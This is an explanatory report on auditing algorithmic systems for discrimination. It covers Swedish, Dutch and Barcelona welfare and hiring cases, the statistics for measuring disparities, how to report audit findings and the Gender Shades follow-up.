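Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed money for looking after a sick child. It refused to give details of the system to Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, arguing that this information would help people evade checks. The reporters went instead to the agency's supervisory inspectorate, which had studied the system in 2018 and still had the figures.

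The inspectorate supplied aggregate data on about 6,100 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked roughly 1,000 at random and the algorithm had picked the rest. The random group made the audit possible because it showed the makeup of the claimants before the algorithm chose among them. In November 2024 the reporters published their finding that the algorithm disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree, including many who had done nothing wrong.

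The agency maintained that its system was lawful. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025, and the agency took the system out of use during the inspection. The authority then closed the case without ruling on whether the system broke the law. The reporters did not have the model, so they could not determine which variables caused the disparities.

### Rotterdam: a model and its training data

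Rotterdam had used a machine-learning model with 315 variables to rank welfare recipients for investigation. It gave Lighthouse Reports the model file and the training data, which covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. La Quadrature du Net referred its readers to this case as an alternative to testing with invented households, because the journalists had data on real people as well as the formula.

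Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* could change one characteristic at a time while keeping the others at realistic values. In 2023 they reported that being female, being young, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch each raised a person's score. Some variables recorded case workers' personal impressions of the claimant. The training data also didn't separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so even perfect predictions could not have distinguished fraudsters from people who had made mistakes.

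A higher score for women does not by itself prove that the model was wrong about them. To test that, an auditor needs reliable outcomes for people the city did not select, which a file of past investigations does not contain. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, after an outside review warned that some of the data could produce biased results. The later publication gave other cities a detailed account of how such a system worked.

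### DUO and Amsterdam: agencies that cooperated

The Dutch student-finance agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To decide whose address to check, it used a simple profile based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Lawyers noticed that nearly all the students who came to them after being accused had a migration background. Journalists reported this in June 2023, and DUO suspended the profile.

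DUO asked the foundation Algorithm Audit to investigate, so the work was closer to a commissioned audit than a third-party one. DUO held no data on migration background and could not have measured the disparity from its own files. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to the population register and returned only group totals. In 2024 these totals confirmed that the profile had given higher risk scores to students with a non-European migration background and that DUO had checked them more often. The profile did not use origin as a variable. The education minister apologised that March, and in November the government announced that it would compensate more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million.

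Amsterdam tried to prevent such problems before using its model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications to find those that needed investigation. The model used 15 characteristics, none of which directly recorded nationality or gender. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data until the gap largely disappeared. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates still objected to having such a system at all.

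In a three-month pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the reverse of the original pattern. It also did no better than case workers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project that year and later shared its results with Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, which published them in June 2025. If the auditors had tested the adjusted model only on historical records, they would have approved it, because the reversed bias appeared only with new applicants.

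### Barcelona Activa: seven stages of a job service

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through a whole hiring process. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers through TalentClue, a commercial search platform. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. Barcelona Activa assigns it to an analyst.
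3. The analyst translates it into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns some of the profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The audit used about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But there were gaps at the shortlist:

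| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women's profiles also went to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 a year lower on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

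Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of overall outcomes would have passed the system, but that depends on which outcome the auditor measures. Shortlisting rates for all men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, so an auditor who compared shortlists instead of hires would have seen a problem. The equality in hires is also less certain than the gap in shortlisting, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

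By 2022 the gap had narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3. Overall shortlisting had also fallen, from about 18% to 9%, but halving both men's and women's rates would only have reduced the gap to 3.25 points. Women's position relative to men's therefore seems to have improved.

The figure for non-binary candidates is much less certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them and 11.89% of men, an impact ratio of 0.295. The data include 285 non-binary candidates, of whom 10 were shortlisted, compared with about 34 at the men's rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the ratio could easily be somewhat higher or lower, and Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative. If the 285 are entries, like the totals for men and women, they may represent fewer people. The audit also reports that no non-binary candidate's profile went forward to an employer. That means little, because only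 one or two would have gone forward at the rate for Spanish candidates, 0.518%.

Some of the audit's figures are inconsistent as reported. It gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% for candidates from outside the EU and a group size of 242, which would mean that about 0.2 people were forwarded. It also gives the share of records lacking gender as 24%, yet counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women among 497,000 entries. The figures may refer to different sets of records, but readers need to know which sets.

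The records also lack much of the information needed to explain the gaps. They contain no qualifications or work experience, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. TalentClue did not disclose its matching logic to Barcelona Activa or the auditors. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which profiles the search left out or why an analyst rejected someone. A disparity in the shortlist could therefore come from the candidates, the platform or the analyst. The records also include nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

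The European Union funded the work through a research project, under terms that restricted it to bias. Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, whose method the audit applied. She recommends that agencies monitor such systems continuously, possibly with help from independent evaluators, a service that a firm like hers could sell. Missing records prevented her own audit from finding the cause, so the case for better records does not depend on her commercial interest.

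### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All these audits are weakened by missing outcomes. An agency learns whether a claimant was overpaid only if it checks, and it does not check most claimants. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 are overpaid. If inspectors check 400 claimants at random in the first district and 100 in the second, they will find about 40 overpayments in the first and 10 in the second. The first district will appear to have four times as many overpayments as the second, although both have the same number.

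Dividing by the number of checks solves the problem here, because both figures become 10%. It fails when inspectors choose whom to check. If they visit the second district only after a tip-off, half of their visits there might uncover an overpayment, and that district would look worse. An auditor with only these files can calculate how often checks found an overpayment, but not how many overpayments the agency missed or whether it missed more in one group than in another.

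A model trained on records of past inspections can repeat the inspectors' habits. If it then selects the next claimants to check and learns from those results, it may reinforce the bias. The recorded outcomes can also be biased, for instance if inspectors treat one group's mistakes as fraud and another's as oversights. Comparing a model's predictions with those outcomes would make the model look accurate.

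Random checks are the best remedy for selection bias. CNAF checks 6,000 randomly chosen files a year, and built its 2026 model on 12,000 of them instead of on files that its old score had selected. It also keeps the model unchanged for several years, to avoid training it on the results of checks it prompted. But an unchanged model goes out of date. The previous one relied on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026.

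An auditor can ask an agency to run its score on the random files and report the errors for each group. This would show whom the score misses as well as whom it wrongly flags, and the agency could release the results as totals, without personal data. The method works less well for small groups. In CNAF's sample, 18% of files contained a large and lasting overpayment. A group that makes up 1% of claimants would have about 60 files in a year's sample, and at that rate about 11 of them would contain such an overpayment.

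## Measuring a disparity and how certain it is

A gap between two groups' selection rates can come from how the system works or from chance differences in who applied. An auditor therefore has to report the size of the gap and how much chance could have changed it.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose screening software selects 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 54 of 150 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the impact ratio is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With three or more groups, the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one.

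The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore combine it with a pooled two-proportion z-test, and count a disparity as adverse impact only if it meets both standards. The test starts by assuming that the system selects both groups at the same underlying rate, then measures how unusual the observed gap would be. If *a* and *b* are the selection rates, *m* and *n* the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together, then

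z = (*a* − *b*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*))

In the example, *p* is 354/750, or 0.472, and the denominator is 0.0456, so z is 0.14/0.0456, or about 3.07. If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5% of tests, the usual cut-off, and a value as extreme as 3.07 would occur in about 2 tests out of 1,000.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well:

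(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

The table compares the example with a smaller one that has the same selection rates. The intervals for the ratio come from a similar calculation on its logarithm.

| | Larger sample | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 300 of 600 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B selected | 54 of 150 | 18 of 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| z | 3.07 | 1.77 |
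| Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | 14 (5 to 23) | 14 (−1 to 29) |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.57 to 0.90 | 0.49 to 1.07 |

In the larger sample, the auditor may conclude that the software selects group B at a lower rate and that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the z-test only checks whether the gap differs from zero. The interval for the ratio extends to 0.90, so the auditor can't be confident that the underlying ratio is below 0.8.

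From the smaller sample, the auditor can report that group B did worse among these applicants, but not that the software caused the difference. The auditor cannot conclude that the software treats the groups alike either, because the data are also consistent with a gap of 29 points.

In very large samples, even a very small disparity can be statistically significant. With 200,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% give a z of about 3.2, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.99. According to Chien and colleagues, US courts generally look for a disparity that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

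The formulas also assume that each decision is independent, which is false if the same people apply repeatedly. Galdón-Clavell applied chi-square tests, which make the same assumption, to Barcelona Activa's 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. One candidate could appear in many pairings, so the reported p-values overstate how certain the results are. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping one randomly chosen application per person.

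An auditor who has every decision from a period can measure the gap in those decisions directly, without a z-test. The test is still useful for judging whether the same process would be likely to produce a gap among other applicants.

### Choosing the sample size

Before collecting data, the auditor should decide on the smallest gap worth finding and how likely the test should be to find it. A common choice is 80%. With groups of equal size, each then needs about

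*n* = 7.84 × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / (*a* − *b*)²

7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of finding the gap. To detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor needs about 385 people per group. Rates of 10% and 8% have the same impact ratio but require about 3,200 people per group, because the gap is only two percentage points.

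If group A is four times as large as group B, detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% takes about 237 people from B and 949 from A. Even with unlimited data on A, the auditor would need nearly 190 people from B, so finding more members of the smaller group is usually the best use of extra effort.

Sometimes the auditor can't choose the sample size because the agency has a limited number of records. The auditor can instead calculate the smallest gap that a sample of that size is likely to detect. With 200 people in group A and 50 in group B, and a selection rate of 50% in A, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 21 points and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Ferrara calls for auditors to work out this smallest detectable disparity for each group. Readers can then tell whether "no significant difference" is reassuring or whether the test was too weak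 to find much.

Auditors should also fix the sample size in advance. If they keep testing as they add applicants and stop as soon as z passes 1.96, the false alarm rate will be far higher than 5%.

### How totals hide disparities

Suppose that an employer uses the same software for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 (A compared with B) | 2.9 |
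| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (B compared with A) | 2.8 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would find perfect equality, although group A is at a disadvantage in one job and group B in the other. Bommasani and colleagues found a related pattern in data from the hiring company pymetrics, where every racial group's overall ratio was above 0.8 but many individual positions had adverse impact. They argue that auditors should measure each position separately, because the US guidelines were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer in a particular job.

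The same reasoning applies outside hiring. A welfare agency's national figures can hide opposite disparities in two regional offices if each office sets its own cut-off. The auditor should analyse the data at the level where somebody makes the decision, and preferably choose that level before seeing the results. However, splitting the data leaves fewer people in each comparison and increases the number of tests.

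### Testing many jobs or groups

If a system is fair and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor flags. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

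The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 0.05. For six jobs, the list might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.017 | No |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.033 | No |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.480 | 0.050 | No |

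The auditor finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, here rank 3, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. Rank 2 is therefore flagged even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Without a correction, the auditor would have flagged four jobs. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/6, would have flagged only one.

The correction can change an audit's main figure considerably. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, it reduced the number of positions with adverse impact for Black applicants from 136 to 82 out of 772. The researchers use the corrected figures but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer. An auditor who sets out to test one job because of a complaint has run only one test and needs no correction, but one who tests hundreds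 of jobs and reports the worst does need it, and has to count every test, including those that found nothing.

### Small and overlapping groups

Some harms affect only people who belong to two groups at once, such as the darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. But combining attributes quickly makes groups too small to measure reliably. Five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands produce 40 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average 25 per group.

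The z-test is unreliable when a group contains only a few selected or rejected people. Fisher's exact test is more reliable in these cases because it calculates the probability directly from the ways the selections could be divided between the groups. Galdón-Clavell used it for the 285 entries on non-binary candidates in Barcelona.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which is also part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes choosing the method by group size. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which works much like the z-test. For small groups, it uses Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible.

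Suppose a system selects 2 of 12 people in a small group and 30% of everyone else, giving an impact ratio of 0.56. If the auditor starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, the group's underlying rate has a 95% probability of being between 5% and 45%. The data are therefore consistent with a severe disparity, no disparity, or an advantage for the group. With so few people, the starting assumption affects the result, so the auditor should state it.

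Some audits leave out small groups. Bommasani and colleagues analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result. New York City's law on hiring software lets auditors omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this can exclude the people most exposed to bias. In their census figures, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04% of New York's population. People of two or more races make up 3.4%, but the men and women in that group each make up less than 2%.

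A group's percentage share of applicants is also a poor guide to whether there are enough data. Two per cent of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, plenty for most tests, whereas 2% of 500 is ten. If a group is too small, the auditor can combine several years of records or seek out more of its members instead of omitting it. If neither is possible, the report can still give the raw counts and the interval, as long as the counts don't identify anyone.

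### When nobody recorded the group

All these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. The simplest way to find out is to ask, but many people don't answer. Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' data, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. The form also used US racial categories, which may not have suited applicants in India or Britain.

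Missing answers to demographic questions distort a measured disparity most when people who withhold them fare differently from those who don't. An auditor can compare the selection rates of applicants who did and didn't answer. A large difference is a warning that the measured disparity may be distorted, but similar rates don't prove that the people who answered are typical of their own demographic group.

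If an organisation never asked, the auditor may have to infer group membership. In the United States, a common method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If the person's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents, the probability that the person is Black is

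(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.67

Chien and colleagues report that the 2022 settlement between the US government and Meta specified a version of BISG for measuring who sees housing adverts. They warn that the method adds uncertainty, which the auditor has to carry through to the final figures.

Wrong guesses about group membership often make a disparity look smaller. In the first example, group A's selection rate was 50% and group B's was 36%. If a fifth of the people the auditor assigns to each group belong to the other, the measured rates become 47.2% and 38.8%. The impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.82, so the software appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

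BISG can also exaggerate a disparity because it relies on addresses. It is more likely to identify people as Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a lender's model penalises those neighbourhoods, the people whom BISG identifies as Black will do worse than Black applicants in general.

The best check is to obtain self-reported race for some of the same applicants and measure how often the inference is wrong. An auditor who knew the one-fifth error rate in the example could recover the original rates, although the interval would be wider. A statistical office can sometimes avoid guessing by linking records to official data, as in the audit of the Dutch student-finance agency DUO.

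Inferring people's race also can't replace recording it for every purpose. Chien and colleagues describe a 2007 settlement over claims that the insurer Allstate charged minority customers more. Allstate kept no data on its customers' race, so the people covered by the settlement could not be notified.

### When to control for qualifications

A system's owner will often reply that the groups differ in some relevant way. The auditor can test whether that difference explains the disparity by comparing people who are alike in that respect, either by grouping them into categories (stratification) or by using a regression, which can adjust for several factors at once.

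Suppose a system selects 80% of applicants with a degree and 10% of those without, whatever their group. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, the system selects 52% of A and 31% of B, an impact ratio of 0.60. Among people with the same education, the ratio is 1. The degree may justify the gap for an engineering job, but for a job packing boxes, favouring people with degrees is probably the harm, and controlling for education would hide it.

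The same factor can be a fair control in one audit and not in another. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, the bank attributed individual decisions to credit scores, debts, income and similar factors. The regulator's regression analysis found no disparate impact, according to Chien and colleagues. In the SafeRent case, the tenants objected to the use of credit scores. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit histories, and that housing vouchers guaranteed the landlord's rent anyway. An auditor who compared only applicants with equal credit scores would have missed much of the effect the tenants were complaining about.

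In Barcelona Activa's records, analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 5.80% of candidates from other EU countries. Galdón-Clavell had no data on language skills or whether foreign qualifications were recognised, so the gap may partly reflect legitimate requirements.

Controlling for education could hide part of the disparity between men and women. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications about 40% less often than those who had only finished secondary school, and women held more of the higher qualifications. Comparing men and women with equal education would leave out this penalty, which falls more heavily on women. The penalty may be reasonable for entry-level jobs, but the auditor should report it so that readers can judge.

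Galdón-Clavell chose stratification over regression partly because non-specialists can follow it and managers can act on the result for a particular category. The records also covered too few relevant factors for a regression to adjust for much. Regression is more useful when several factors are relevant, because dividing people by all of them at once soon leaves very small groups.

Ferrara proposes another method for rankings whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that legitimate factors can explain, then tests whether the remainders are related. The auditor still has to decide which factors are legitimate.

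Disparities measured with and without controls answer different questions, so it makes sense to report both. US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must first show that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

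### What the 0.8 threshold can settle

Whether a system passes the four-fifths rule can depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If a benefits system approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold. But the system rejects 10% of group B and only 2% of group A, five times the rate. If a wrongful rejection is the harm, the auditor should compare rejection rates as well. When selection rates are very low, a small difference can fail the rule, as with rates of 2% and 1.5%, which differ by half a percentage point.

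Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but a ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer broke the law. Nor is a ratio above 0.8 enough to establish fairness. New York City's law on hiring software requires auditors to calculate the ratio but does not penalise a low one, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino.

The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government, concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed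 references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

The EEOC plans to rescind its own version. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the agency's July agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Auditors should check whether the agency has issued the final rule before citing the guidelines as current. Title VII has not changed, and National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it.

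A separate EEOC proposal may matter more to auditors because it would end employers' duty to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors need those records to calculate an impact ratio, but they don't need an official threshold.

Galdón-Clavell points out that EU and Spanish law prohibit indirect discrimination but set no numerical threshold. An auditor in Europe can still compare results with 0.8 if they state in the report that it is a US convention. Expressing the gap as a number of people also helps. In the first example, the software selected 54 members of group B, 21 fewer than the 75 it would have selected at group A's rate.

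## Reporting the findings and following them up

An auditor who has measured a disparity still has to convince people who did not watch the work. The report needs to include more than the headline figure, because the system's owner will look for mistakes and other researchers may want to repeat the test.

### What a report has to contain

| Item | What the auditor should state | Why readers need it |
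|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | The product, its version if known, and the first and last day of testing | Talenteria replaced the models in Privacy International's test soon afterwards |
| Access | What the auditor could query or read, for how long, and what the owner could veto or redact | METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident |
| Funding | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any other business with the owner | The name "Eticas" appears on both paid and unpaid audits |
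| Scope left out | Groups, languages and parts of the system that the auditor did not test | Barcelona Activa's records included nobody aged 55 or over |
| Sampling | How people or cases entered the sample, and how many dropped out | The Uber drivers had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers |
| Code and data | What is public, what is not, and why | Without the data, nobody can resolve inconsistent figures like those in the Barcelona audit |
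| Uncertainty | Intervals, the number of tests, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected | "No significant difference" means little if a group had only 50 people |
| The owner's reply | The owner's objections, and the auditor's answer to each | The owner may have found a mistake or counted errors differently |

Readers can rerun the analysis if the code is published, but they can rarely repeat the test itself, because a chatbot or a feed changes from month to month. Someone who sends the same queries a year later is testing a different system. The auditor should save every original response with its date and time, and publish the responses with the code if privacy allows.

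### Newsroom methods, academic papers and audit cards

The Markup published companion articles called "Show Your Work" with its larger investigations. Reporters presented their findings to general readers in the main story and used the companion article to explain how they had collected the data, what they had calculated and where the method was weak, usually with links to data and code. For its investigation of Amazon's product rankings, for example, the newsroom trained a model to predict where products would appear. Birhane and colleagues judged that The Markup's audits were often more thorough and easier to reproduce than some academic studies. The drawback is that a newsroom chooses who checks its work.

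An academic journal or conference chooses who reviews an audit paper. The reviewers can demand changes or reject the paper, though they usually don't rerun the code. Review also takes time. *Nature* published the sock-puppet study of TikTok more than a year after the election it examined.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist that an auditor can publish separately or inside a longer report. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditor must also justify the main choices, state assumptions and limitations, and give obsolescence criteria, which are changes to the system, such as further training, that would make the findings out of date.

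The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item and 2 for full information. The average score was 1.30 for limitations, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Only three reports gave any information about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and they mostly described the people whose performance the evaluators had compared with the model's. None gave criteria for when its findings would be out of date.

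Thirteen of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, so the scores are weak evidence of how journalists or academics report. The scores also measure disclosure rather than quality, so an auditor who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a card cannot prove its entries are true.

A card is quick to read and makes omissions obvious, but it can't replace a full account of the method. An auditor could put one at the start of a Markup-style article and submit the same work to a journal later.

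### What the owner's documents add

Some developers publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. An organisation may also keep a decision log, which records each case, the score, the model version and what staff did next. An auditor can use the log to find out how often staff overrule the score, which they could not learn by testing the model.

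Documents can also reveal choices that accuracy tests cannot, such as whom a company counts as a celebrity. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined face-analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai that could recognise celebrities. Clarifai gave users its list of celebrities, and about 75% of the people on it whose ethnicity the researchers could establish were white. The share was 37% in the dataset the researchers used to estimate Microsoft's list. Amazon did not release a list.

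*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assessors examine the whole process of building and running a system. They interview people ranging from managers to those the system affects, rate the organisation's practices against a rubric and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The method depends on the owner's cooperation, which most third-party auditors don't have.

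A model card or an interview gives the owner's account of the system, so the report should distinguish what the owner told the auditor from what the auditor checked.

### Publishing the test without giving it away

If an auditor publishes every test case, the owner can tune the system to those cases. Raji and colleagues expected this to happen with their own test set, because its celebrity photographs came from a public collection that any company could train on.

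Publicity can also make later audits harder. In September 2019 IBM, one of the companies audited in *Gender Shades*, removed facial recognition from its public programming interface. Kairos, a smaller company named in a later audit, moved its service behind an expensive paywall. These restrictions meant that fewer developers could build on a flawed product, but they also made it harder for auditors to test products that business customers might still be using.

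Privacy is another reason to withhold some data. People in a test set may never have agreed to be included, and the privacy risk is greatest for small groups whose members are easy to identify. System owners can also use people's data without their consent when they respond to an audit. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed reuse, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to facial recognition research.

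A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, code, totals and some of the cases, and keep the rest for the next test. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the unpublished cases, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Readers can later confirm that the auditor did not swap the cases to get a particular result.

### Notice and the right of reply

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a sequence in which a body such as a regulator or the public asks for an explanation, the responsible party answers, and the two discuss it. A judgement follows, then possibly a sanction and changes to the system. Kun observes that accounts of AI accountability often leave out the discussion. An auditor can start this discussion by showing the system's owner the findings before publishing them.

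For *Gender Shades*, the auditors followed a procedure that security researchers use to report software flaws. They sent the paper, without the companies' names, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017 (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019, *Actionable Auditing*). The results, with the companies named, became public 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. IBM had responded with results from an updated version of its system, and Buolamwini presented those as well.

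IBM's figures also show why auditors should answer a company's reply properly. On its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% that August. IBM had counted only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. A customer who relies on every answer would see an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

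Giving the system's owner advance notice of the findings carries risks, so the auditor should finish collecting evidence and archive it first. Evidence can disappear quickly, as when Meta deleted scam adverts that Japanese regulators were likely to find. The owner needs the method, the main figures and enough examples to check them, but not the unpublished cases or the names of participants. A fixed deadline stops the owner's reply from delaying publication, and it can be short if people are being harmed in the meantime.

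If the owner proves that the report contains a mistake, the auditor corrects it. If the owner replies that it has since changed the system, the finding still applies to the version and dates in the report.

### What happened to the companies in *Gender Shades*

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament. They added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates in classifying gender:

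| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors' notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men but did make errors on other groups, the same kind of gap that the other three companies had just reduced.

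Two details suggest that naming the companies caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their new versions. The error rate also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the study had focused on, though that group had the most room for improvement.

The comparison cannot prove that naming companies made them improve, because nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Either company might have started out worse and improved just as much without being named. The comparison also covered only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. Auditors could run a stronger test by examining many companies, naming a randomly chosen half and retesting them all. But they would be hiding known failures from the other companies' customers for months.

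Later results fit the same explanation. By October 2019, after the follow-up had named Amazon, Raji and colleagues found a gap of only 0.5 percentage points between the groups for which Amazon classified gender best and worst. Clarifai, which no public audit had tested on this task, had a gap of 19.1 points. This test used photographs of celebrities, while the earlier one used photographs of parliamentarians, so Amazon's 0.5 and its earlier 31.4% are not directly comparable.

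In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to US police, at least temporarily. These decisions came during mass protests over police violence against Black people, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences of the 341 academic studies they had collected and of audits in five other fields:

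| Field | What they reviewed | Consequences they found |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 341 studies | Often unclear; sometimes a changed product or a withdrawn dataset |
| Journalism | ProPublica and The Markup | Changes to products, lawsuits and action by regulators |
| Civil society | Six organisations | Court victories, such as an order stopping algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho |
| Law firms | Three firms | Foxglove, a non-profit, helped to end a British exam-grading algorithm and a visa-screening tool; the effects of the two commercial firms' work are mostly unknown |
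| Consultancies and corporate audits | Mainly three consultancies | Mostly unknown; HireVue dropped facial analysis, but only after a formal complaint to the FTC |
| Government | The UK privacy regulator and the US standards agency NIST | Fines from the UK regulator, including £12.7 million for TikTok; NIST's guidance has influenced policy, but NIST cannot enforce it |

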